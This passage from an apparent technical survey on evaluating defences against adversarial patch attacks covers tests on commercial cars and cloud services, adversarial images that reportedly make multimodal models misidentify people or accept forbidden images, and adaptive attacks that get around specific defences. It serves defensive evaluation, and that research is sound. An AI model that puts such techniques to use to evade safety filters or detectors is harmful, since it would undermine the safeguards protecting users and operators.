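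If an insider with access to the model's weights publishes a universal patch, people without that access can use it too, so the number of people who can run a white-box attack is a poor guide to how many can benefit from one.

### What attacks cost and what real attackers do

Reports of gradient-based attacks outside research are rare. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures, and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

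Apruzzese and colleagues then looked at a commercial phishing-page detector that uses image classifiers. In July 2022, it marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. The researchers went through about 4,600 to collect 100 that might have been adversarial examples. These pages used simple tricks such as blurring the company's logo (23 pages), cropping (20) or changing the style of its name (25). The researchers think it unlikely that the attackers computed gradients, but they cannot rule it out. In the slides for their 2023 conference talk, they answer the question of whether real attackers do so with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

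This sample includes only attacks that partly succeeded, because a fully successful attack makes the detector confident that a phishing page is harmless, and the page is never flagged as uncertain. These attackers could also alter their web pages in many ways, whereas a patch attacker controls only a small area.

A 2021 phishing competition showed that the number of queries is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. Contestants had to alter ten pages to get past seven detectors. Of the four teams that succeeded with all ten pages, the winners used the fewest queries, 320, but needed two people and 42 days. One person needed 608 queries and 12 days. A team that made 9,982 queries probably automated most of the work. An attacker who pays for skilled labour but not for queries would prefer the last approach.

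Deployed systems can also make queries less useful. Facebook's spam filter has several layers. The first blocks automated activity, and a blocked user usually cannot tell which layer blocked them. An attacker who could easily run a query attack on the image classifier alone may get no usable feedback from the complete system.

The effort an attack takes can be a reason to doubt that anyone would use a patch at all. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign could cover the sign or take it down. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews reported "real-world" attacks, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its reasons for doubting the risk include that some attacks would not achieve a real attacker's goal, and that some were carried out by academics and nobody has a clear motive to repeat them. If a patch attack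 is not worth the effort, a black-box test of it is no more relevant than a white-box one.

For systems where patches are worth the trouble, a simple formula shows how much rare attackers matter. Let q_s be the share of attack attempts that use patches made in setting s, and let a_s be the success rate of those patches. The overall success rate is

$$R=\sum_s q_s\,a_s$$

Suppose transferred patches succeed 5% of the time and adaptive white-box patches 95% of the time. If one attempt in 20 uses a white-box patch and the rest use transferred patches, the white-box attempts contribute 0.05 × 95% = 4.75 percentage points to the overall success rate, and the transferred patches contribute 0.95 × 5% = 4.75. The overall rate is 9.5%, almost twice the 5% measured in the transfer test alone. The survey cannot supply the values of q_s because it counts exposed systems, not attacks. These values could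 also change quickly if a single patch were published.

### Why a good black-box score may not last

A defence can do well in a black-box test because the attack was weak, as the widely varying results for universal patches on VGG showed. Athalye and Carlini say that defences that do badly in white-box tests also tend to do badly in black-box tests. A white-box failure is therefore a warning even for someone who expects only black-box attackers.

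Attacks also improve after a product's release. Developers can test only against the attacks they know, but a car or camera may stay in use for ten years. White-box scores can fall over time too, but a strong adaptive attack is usually closer to the worst case already, so later attacks have less room to improve on it.

### Patches on commercial cars

The most informative test of patches on deployed systems used traffic signs. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) put stickers on real signs and drove four recent car models past them, all from brands that sell well in the US. Two of the models could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limit signs, which gave five combinations of car and sign.

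The researchers chose three attacks from earlier papers that were designed to hide a sign from the detector and had reportedly worked on models other than the one used to make them. They had no access to the cars' own models, so they made the patches on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, as substitutes. They tested 30 combinations of attack, substitute model, car and sign, three times each. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed to react to it.

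Only two of the 30 combinations worked, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between academic models. Both figures come from transfer attacks, so the attacker's knowledge does not explain the difference. The laboratory results did not predict which attack would work, either:

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Successful combinations on the cars |
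|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Both successes involved stop signs and the same car, and both attacks worked in all three runs. The 18.9% figure for RP2 therefore understated the danger to that car, and the 89.8% figure for FTE overstated the danger to the four cars as a group. The FTE paper had reported success against a commercial car, as had *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) with printed signs made in a black-box setting, but success on one vehicle is weak evidence about others.

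Wang and colleagues suspect that the cars' memory is a major reason for the failures. They showed a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. A patch meant to hide a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the car might detect the sign, while a patch meant to make a false sign appear has to work only once.

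Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign, and a patch hides the sign 90% of the time at each chance. The patch hides the sign throughout the approach 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. A patch that creates a false sign 10% of the time at each chance succeeds at least once in 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% of approaches. Successive video frames are not independent, so the real effect would be smaller. But when Wang and colleagues accounted for the system's memory of earlier detections, the success rates of some attacks fell from about 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even in white-box tests.

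Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it recognised stop signs despite all six attacks, while the car that two attacks fooled had memory. Differences between the cars' models and the two public detectors probably also matter.

The test conditions may also have made hiding attacks harder. For safety, the cars drove at 5 miles per hour, taking about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres. At 30 miles per hour they would take under 4 seconds, leaving much less time to detect the sign. Three runs are also too few to rule out occasional success, since a patch that works half the time would fail all three runs one time in eight. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the US in 2023, but that figure counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested one model from each of four.

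### Cloud services and multimodal models

Tests on online services have mostly used faint changes to the whole image. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) sent altered images to four commercial image recognition services. They tried 180 combinations of substitute model, training method and attack algorithm, with 200 original images for each of two tasks. For object recognition, Google's service misclassified an average of 23.2% of the altered images, Baidu's 19.3%, Amazon's 7.1% and Alibaba's 6.4%. They picked the original images at random, so these percentages may include images that the services would have misclassified even without the changes.

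Mao and colleagues interpret the averages as what an inexperienced attacker could expect from a random combination. A better choice helps considerably, since the single-step attack FGSM transferred about 12 percentage points more often than two slower attacks that search for the smallest successful change. An evaluator who used only those two would have underestimated the risk, even though both are powerful when the attacker has the target's gradients.

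Newer multimodal models, which answer questions about images, are also vulnerable to old methods. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary PGD on a set of public CLIP models, which match images with text. The altered images transferred to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2, among others. In hundreds of attempts to make the models misidentify people or accept forbidden images, success rates ranged from 22% to 100%. They consider these figures lower bounds, because an attacker could test several versions of an image and use the best. They date the technique to 2016, so an old attack can become a practical problem when people use models in new ways.

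*RedPhys* (2026) tested 12 black-box attacks on models including Gemini-3-Flash, where they succeeded 32.0% to 61.9% of the time. Gemini-3-Flash also got 31.5% of the unaltered images wrong, so the success rates measure the effect of the attacks only if they exclude such errors. One of the attacks, PhysPatch, changes only selected regions of the image. The others spread noise over the whole image, generate a new image or add misleading text.

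| Test | Target | What the attacker changed | Patches? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Four car models | Stickers on traffic signs | Yes | 2 of 30 combinations succeeded |
| Mao and colleagues | Four cloud services | Small changes to the whole image | No | 6.4% to 23.2% misclassified |
| *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* | Six multimodal models | Small changes to the whole image | No | 22% to 100% success |
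| *RedPhys* | Gemini-3-Flash | Mostly the whole image, or added text | One method of 12 | 32.0% to 61.9% success |

The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that limited access does not prevent effective attacks on deployed models. The evidence supports this for whole-image changes but is much thinner for patches. Ai and colleagues tested their HardPatch attack, which changes only a few regions of the image, on open models. High success rates with whole-image noise do not show that patches would work as well.

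### Printed patches under real light and at real angles

A patch loses some of its effectiveness when it is printed and filmed, whatever the attacker knew when making it. Many digital tests paste a flat, evenly lit square onto the image. On a real sign, the patch tilts with the surface, and shade or glare changes its colours.

REAP, a benchmark by Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), simulates these effects on more than 14,000 traffic signs in real street photographs. For each sign, it provides a geometric transformation to fit a patch to the sign's pose and a lighting transformation to match the sign's brightness. If white paint on a shaded sign has a pixel value of 0.5 and black paint has a value of 0.1, a patch pixel with value v becomes 0.1 + 0.4v. The patch then keeps only 40% of its contrast and may stop working if it depends on sharp contrast.

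REAP found that an attack's success in simpler simulations did not predict its success under these more realistic conditions. It concluded that patches may be less of a threat than earlier work had suggested. A rendered patch has not gone through a printer or the camera's image processing, so even a realistic simulation does not replace a physical test.

Zheng and colleagues printed their patches and used an iPhone to capture 540 frames with 30 types of patch, at distances of up to 9 metres, five light levels and angles from −90° to 90°. Detection improved with distance, from an average precision of about 60% close to the camera to 85% at 9 metres. Brighter light weakened the attacks and helped the defences. The defences did worst when the camera was within about 30° of straight ahead, where average precision was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. A test that averages over all angles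 would therefore understate the risk at a doorway where people walk straight towards the camera.

Defences that did well in digital tests generally did well on the photographs too. PAD was the exception. It was a close second to NutNet in the digital test but fell behind many other defences on the photographs because it masked people. A stronger digital attack might not have exposed this weakness, because the mistake involves people rather than the patch.

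If the 540 frames were spread evenly, each type of patch had only 18. Eighteen frames can show broad trends, but not how a particular patch performs at each combination of distance, light and angle.

### Case 1: a closed cloud classifier

Suppose a company offers an online image classifier that customers use to screen uploaded pictures. The company trained the model from scratch, keeps the weights on its own servers and has added a patch defence. Anyone with an account can submit images and see the labels and scores.

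An outside attacker can query the service or try a transferred patch, so estimates of present risk should rely most on black-box tests. Among these, query attacks on the complete service should count most because they use the scores it returns. Transfer attacks should count second. They are usually weaker, but the provider cannot detect them by looking for suspicious series of queries.

The company can work out a query budget from its prices and rate limits. If it charges $1.50 per 1,000 images and accepts ten images per second, an attack with 10,000 queries takes 17 minutes and costs $15, a price that will deter almost no one. A universal patch that needs 3 million queries would cost $4,500 and take about three and a half days, which gives the company time to notice. The first test should allow as many queries as one account can make before the company blocks it, and a second should allow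 more in case the attacker opens several accounts.

A patch test also covers only part of the risk here, because someone who uploads a picture can alter all of it. The company should test against whole-image noise as well.

The company should still run an adaptive white-box attack, which is easy because it has the weights. The result would count for little in estimating present risk, but it would show what could happen if an employee or intruder copied the model. This test matters most if the company wants to claim that no patch of a given size can defeat the service, though only a certificate could establish that claim. If the company had instead fine-tuned a public model, its first tests should include patches made on the public model.

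### Case 2: a camera with an open-weight detector

Suppose a company sells a security camera that raises an alarm when someone enters a closed area. The camera runs a public detector that the company fine-tuned slightly, and a published patch defence protects it. The detector and the defence are both stored on the device.

Here an outsider may have almost everything that a white-box attack requires. The original detector and the defence are available online. Someone who buys the camera may also be able to extract the fine-tuned weights, and can test patches on it as often as they like without the company noticing. The company should therefore rely most on results from an adaptive white-box attack, even when estimating present risk. The attack should optimise the patch over the distances, angles and lighting that the camera will encounter. The company should then print the best patches and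 test them on the real device.

A transfer attack from the original public detector is the next most useful test. It models an attacker who cannot extract the fine-tuned weights, and comparing it with the adaptive attack shows how much protection the fine-tuning gives. Ready-made patches are also worth testing, because people who download a patch may outnumber those who optimise one. Score-based query attacks add less because an attacker with the weights does not need them, though they can still show that a gradient attack was badly designed.

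The company should measure a patch's success per visit rather than per frame. If the camera raises an alarm after detecting a person in a single frame, a patch that hides the person in 95% of frames will usually fail. If the camera needs detections in several consecutive frames, the same patch may succeed. The company should also test cheap alternatives, such as an umbrella or a covered lens. If an umbrella works as well as the best patch, a defence against patches will do little to keep intruders out.

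## Combining and reporting results from several attack settings

Running several attacks on a defence gives several scores. Even the lowest can be too high an estimate of the defence's robustness, since different attacks may succeed on different images.

### Combining attacks image by image

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator takes 500 images that a defended classifier labels correctly. Attack A causes the classifier to mislabel 200 of them, and attack B causes it to mislabel 150, including 80 that it also mislabels under A.

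| | B breaks the image | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A breaks the image | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| A fails | 70 | 230 | 300 |
| Total | 150 | 350 | 500 |

Accuracy under A, the stronger attack, is 300/500 = 60%. But only 230 images, or 46%, survive both attacks.

To write this in general, let s_a(x) be 1 if image x keeps its correct label under attack a, and 0 otherwise. For N images,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \min_a s_a(x)\ \le\ \min_a \frac{1}{N}\sum_x s_a(x)$$

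The left side is the fraction of images that the model classifies correctly under every attack, and the right side is its accuracy under the strongest single attack. Both are upper bounds on worst-case accuracy, but the left side is usually tighter.

The totals for attacks A and B are not enough to work out the combined accuracy. If A and B broke no images in common, 150 images would survive both attacks. If B broke only images that A also breaks, 300 would survive. The combined accuracy could therefore be from 30% to 60%. Evaluators should save each attack's outcome on every image, which also lets other researchers add a new attack without rerunning the old ones.

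Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an image as broken if any of the attacks succeeds, although they note that the strongest single attack often comes close to the combined result. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, automated this method for norm-bounded noise. Their AutoAttack combines three white-box attacks and a query attack with 5,000 queries. On over 50 published classifiers, it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for all but two, and the difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them.

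AutoAttack is still a popular benchmark, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran it on 1,024 images. But AutoAttack does not search for patches or adapt to the defence. Croce and Hein, who introduced it, describe it as a minimal test for new defences.

The combined score only describes an attacker who can find out which attack works on each image. A white-box attacker can do this on their own copy of the system. A transfer attacker who never queries the target has to commit to one patch, as does someone who prints a universal sticker, so the right figure for them is the accuracy under the most effective single patch. Results from gradient attacks don't belong in the combined score for an attacker who can only send queries.

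Chance errors add up in a combined score. If a randomised defence gets an image wrong 5% of the time by chance, ten attempts will produce at least one error on 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% of images, and those images will be counted as broken. The final score should therefore be computed with one patch per image and fresh random draws.

The formula doesn't apply directly to detectors because average precision is not a share of images. For each image, an evaluator can instead keep the patch that leaves the detector least confident about the people in it, then compute AP@0.5 once over the whole set. Each minimum score in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues comes from a single type of patch, so combining patches might lower it further.

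### Sampling error and small differences

A test set is a sample, so a different set of images would give a slightly different accuracy. For an accuracy p measured on n independent images, the 95% interval is approximately

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 50% accuracy, this is ±4.4 points with 500 images and ±9.8 points with 100. Halving the interval takes four times as many images.

The uncertainty is larger for the difference between two defences. If each scores about 50% on its own sample of 500 images, a difference of less than about 6.2 points is too small to rank them. Testing both on the same images helps, because the images on which they agree cancel out. Let b be the number of images that only the first defence gets right under attack, and c the number that only the second gets right. The interval for the difference is then about

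$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose one defence gets 250 of 500 images right and the other gets 230, a difference of 4 percentage points. Let b be the number of images only the first gets right, and c the number only the second gets right. With b = 30 and c = 10, the interval is 4 ± 2.5 points, so the first defence is better against this attack. With b = 120 and c = 100, it is 4 ± 5.8 points, so the order could be chance. The accuracies are the same in both cases, which is another reason to save the outcome for every image.

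For average precision, the evaluator can draw images from the test set at random with replacement, recompute the score, and repeat about 1,000 times to see how much the score varies. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so the evaluator should resample whole videos instead of frames. Six videos are a small sample however many frames they contain.

A difference in mean score can also be too small to rank defences reliably. The top three defences in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues are within 0.6 points of each other, and a slightly different choice of detectors could change their order. NAPGuard ranks third overall but has the highest mean on five of the 11 detectors, ahead of NutNet with four and PAD with two.

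None of these intervals account for the possibility of a better attack. They also don't cover the randomness in training a universal patch, so an evaluator should train several patches from different starting points and report how much their results vary.

### Success rates with different denominators

Attack success rates are hard to compare because papers divide by different numbers of images. In another invented example, a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 test images correctly. An attack makes it mislabel 300 of those 800, and the 200 it already mislabeled stay wrong. The success rate is 37.5% if a paper divides the 300 by the 800 correctly labeled images, and 30% if it divides by all 1,000.

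| What the paper counts as a success | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Newly wrong, among images that were correct | 300/800 | 37.5% |
| Newly wrong, among all images | 300/1,000 | 30% |
| Any wrong answer under attack, among all images | 500/1,000 | 50% |

Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether an image must be classified correctly before the attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that corresponds to the last row, so images the model already gets wrong count as successful attacks.

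The choice of denominator can even make a harmful defence look helpful. Suppose the defended classifier gets only 700 clean images right and the attack causes 210 of them to be misclassified. By the first method, the success rate falls from 37.5% to 30%, but the number of images classified correctly under attack also falls, from 500 to 490.

Papers can avoid this problem by reporting clean accuracy and accuracy under attack over the same full set of images. The 46% in the first example is a share of only the images the model got right before the attack. If those 500 images came from a test set of 625, accuracy under attack over the whole set would be 230/625 = 36.8%. For detectors, the paper should also state whether an attack succeeds when it hides one person or only when it hides everyone in the image.

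### A table with one row per setting

The next table shows how an evaluator might report results for a defence that comes with a proof. All the numbers are invented. Each row uses the same 1,000 images, an untargeted attack, and one square patch of up to 32×32 pixels that the attacker can place anywhere and tailor to each image.

| Setting | Knowledge of model and defence | Patch limits | Steps or queries | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Strongest claim |
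|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive white-box | Model only | One 32×32 square | 1,000 steps, 5 restarts | 78% | 69% | Resists these patches, made for the undefended model |
| Transfer | Four substitutes, published defence | Same | 1,000 steps, no queries | 78% | 72% | Resists patches made on these substitutes |
| Query | Scores from the defended system | Same | 10,000 queries | 78% | 55% | At most 55% against attackers with this budget |
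| Adaptive white-box | Both | Same | 1,000 steps, 5 restarts | 78% | 41% | Worst-case accuracy is at most 41% |
| All attacks, image by image | Both | Same | All of the above | 78% | 37% | Worst-case accuracy is at most 37% |
| Proof | Any | Same | Any | 78% | At least 22% | Worst-case accuracy is at least 22% |

Worst-case accuracy on these images is therefore between 22% and 37%. Sampling error widens the range to roughly 19% to 40% for new images of the same kind. A difference in clean accuracy between rows would probably mean that the evaluator had changed the defence's settings between tests, so the rows would describe different systems.

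The text around the table should give the attacker's goal, how the evaluator chose positions, the loss function, the step size and the number of images. Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of varied, carefully adapted attacks to a long one of similar attacks that ignore the defence. They also ask for code and trained models. In one analysis of published defences, rebuilding the defences took five times as long as attacking them.

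The report should also name the attack software and its version. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 attacks under equal computing budgets, measuring how close each came to the best results of all the attacks combined. On CIFAR-10, one implementation of AutoPGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, scored 90.9%, while the implementation in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a widely used library, scored 26%. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss function.

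### PatchZero, ASD and APEX in the same table

Three published defences show how much a paper's rows can differ. *PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) trains a network to find patch pixels and repaints them with the mean colour. ASD (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) blurs regions with unusually strong detail. APEX (*Adversarial Patch EXterminator*; Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) looks for regions whose statistics don't fit their surroundings, outlines them with Segment Anything and fills them in.

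The table gives accuracy on ImageNet for PatchZero, AP@0.5 for ASD with a noise-trained Faster R-CNN, and mean average precision for APEX on YOLOv3. For ASD and APEX, the attack is AdvPatch. The scores are all percentages, but the measures and attacks differ too much to rank the three defences.

| Defence and test | Knowledge used | Patch limits | Steps | Clean score | Score under attack | Strongest claim |
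|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchZero, naive | Model | 2% of the image, random position | 100 | 81.5 | 74.2 | Resists three attacks made without the defence |
| PatchZero, adaptive | Model and defence | Same | 100 | 81.5 | 55.5 | Worst-case accuracy is at most 55.5% |
| ASD, naive | Model | A patch on each person | Not stated | 96.1 | 93.2 | Resists AdvPatch made without the defence |
| ASD, adaptive | Model and defence | Same | Not stated | 96.1 | 88.0 | Worst-case AP@0.5 is at most 88.0 |
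| APEX, naive | Existing attack | Patches on or near people | Not stated | Not in the main table | 90.2 | Resists this existing attack |
| APEX, adaptive | Part of the defence | Same | 500 epochs | Not in the main table | Curves only | No numerical claim |

Xu and colleagues state that the adaptive attacker knows the whole pipeline, and they use BPDA with a sigmoid to get past the threshold in the patch mask. Their experiments mostly match this threat model:

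| Attack on ImageNet | No defence | PatchZero, naive | PatchZero, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked PGD | 14.35 | 75.60 | 55.46 |
| Masked AutoPGD | 9.40 | 76.80 | 70.02 |
| Masked Carlini-Wagner | 49.57 | 74.24 | – |

ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, so sampling error is under half a point for each score and cannot explain the 20-point drop under masked PGD. The third attack gave the lowest naive score but has no adaptive result. AutoPGD did more damage than PGD without the defence but much less in the adaptive test. This may be because Xu and colleagues limited the strength of AutoPGD's changes inside the patch to 0.3, whereas PGD could use the full range. They also generated the attacks with ART, so rerunning AutoPGD with another implementation would be a useful check.

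Xu and colleagues trained PatchZero partly on adaptive versions of the attacks they tested it against. Carlini and colleagues warn that training on the tested attacks can lead to overestimates of robustness, because a defence may learn to stop only one particular attack. Xu and colleagues tested whether training on one attack protects against the others, but only with naive attacks.

The comparison with other defences is also incomplete. PatchZero beat PatchCleanser by 11 to 13 points under naive PGD and AutoPGD, but PatchCleanser has no adaptive score. PatchZero scored 55.46% under adaptive PGD, which is lower than PatchCleanser's naive score of 64.30%. On a video task under PGD, PatchZero did slightly better against patches covering 10% of the frame (82.67%) than against 5% patches (81.68%), but the difference amounts to only two of the 202 test videos.

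Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker who knows all the parameters, including the defence's, and run three adaptive attacks. The direct attack computes gradients through the whole system. The loss attack adds a penalty on the detail that ASD measures, and the range attack restricts the patch to a narrow band of pixel values.

| AP@0.5 against AdvPatch | Naive | Direct | Loss | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
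| ASD alone | 83.75 | 71.68 | 71.85 | 58.78 |
| ASD with noise-trained detector | 93.21 | 90.04 | 88.00 | 92.71 |

The range attack works because of a simple bound. ASD measures detail at several scales and blurs a region if the detail at level i exceeds 2^(i−1)θ, with θ = 0.17. Zhang and colleagues prove that if no pixel differs from a flat background by more than ε, the detail at level i is at most 2^i ε. The range attack keeps every patch pixel within θ/2 of mid-grey, between 0.415 and 0.585. Setting ε = θ/2 gives

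$$2^i\cdot\frac{\theta}{2} = 2^{i-1}\theta$$

which is exactly the threshold. The inside of the patch therefore never triggers the blurring, though its border might. An evaluator who ran only the direct attack on ASD alone would have reported a score 13 points too high. Yet the range attack was the weakest of the three against the combined defence, since training on faint noise had prepared the detector for faint patches.

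Zhang and colleagues report the lowest score of any single attack, so combining the attacks image by image might give a lower one. AdvPatch was the easiest of the four physical attacks for the combined defence, which scored 54.64 against AdvCaT, which uses camouflage clothing. The paper's average of 77.11 includes two faint-noise attacks on which the detector scored over 93. The average over the four physical attacks alone is 68.69.

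For the clothing pattern AdvTexture, the effect of adapting the attack is unclear. ASD alone scored 85.94 in the naive test and 15.86 in the adaptive one, but the naive score matches the result on real video frames, while the adaptive test used computer-rendered people. Zhang and colleagues also chose θ by comparing scores against AdvPatch, which may slightly favour ASD in the AdvPatch test. They ran no query attack that could expose gradient masking. Still, their digital experiments fit the stated threat model better than those of the other two papers.

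The gap is widest for APEX. Wang, Ni and colleagues assume an attacker who has white-box access to the detector, has the defence's code and data, and fully understands how the defence works. Their main table instead reports results for eight existing patch attacks on five detectors. They mention that most of the patches in the earlier studies came from YOLO-type detectors, so some results on Faster R-CNN may be for transferred patches.

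The adaptive test changes only the loss function. The first new loss counts the boxes whose confidence exceeds a threshold, but as written, this count has no useful gradient because the threshold is hard. The second matches the patch's average colour and contrast to those of its surroundings, but APEX measures mutual information, which is how well one area's pixel values predict its neighbour's. Two areas can have the same average colour and contrast but no mutual information.

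According to the main text, the third loss should disrupt the search for unusual edges. But its formula in the appendix only adds the first two losses together, so none of the three directly targets that search. Wang, Ni and colleagues trained these patches on YOLOv2, which is not among the five detectors in the main table. They report slightly lower scores than under the non-adaptive attack, but show the scores only as curves.

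In the physical test, printed patches succeeded at most 29.71% of the time even without a defence. At 3 metres with Faster R-CNN, the success rate was 0.94% with Jedi and 0.96% with APEX. Telling these two rates apart would take about 1.8 million independent frames for each defence, and only two volunteers wore the patches. The test does show that both defences stopped most of these attacks.

### Faults a reviewer can find without running code

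In 2019, Carlini and colleagues estimated that only one paper re-evaluated earlier defences for every ten that proposed new ones. Reviewers may therefore be the last people to check a result for some time. They can find many faults by comparing a paper's claims with its attack procedure and tables:

- The paper claims white-box robustness, but the researchers made every patch on the undefended model.
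- A black-box claim comes without a query budget, or without naming the substitute models.
- The "adaptive" attack has a new loss function, but the loss doesn't measure what the defence measures, or has no usable gradient.
- The table has adaptive results for some attacks only, and the missing ones include the attack that did best in the naive test.
- The researchers attacked their own defence adaptively but used naive attacks on its rivals, or the other way round. Either choice makes the ranking unfair.
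- The paper claims worst-case robustness, although the attacks used random positions or could change patch pixels only slightly.
- The patches barely harm the undefended model.
- Success rates appear without clean accuracy or a stated denominator.
- The paper averages over many attacks or detectors and leaves out the lowest score.
- It ranks defences by differences of a point or less without giving the number of images, or treats frames from a few videos as independent.
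- The researchers tuned the defence's settings on the same attack and images they used for the final test.
- Evidence for the hardest test consists of example pictures or a curve, while the easier tests have full tables.
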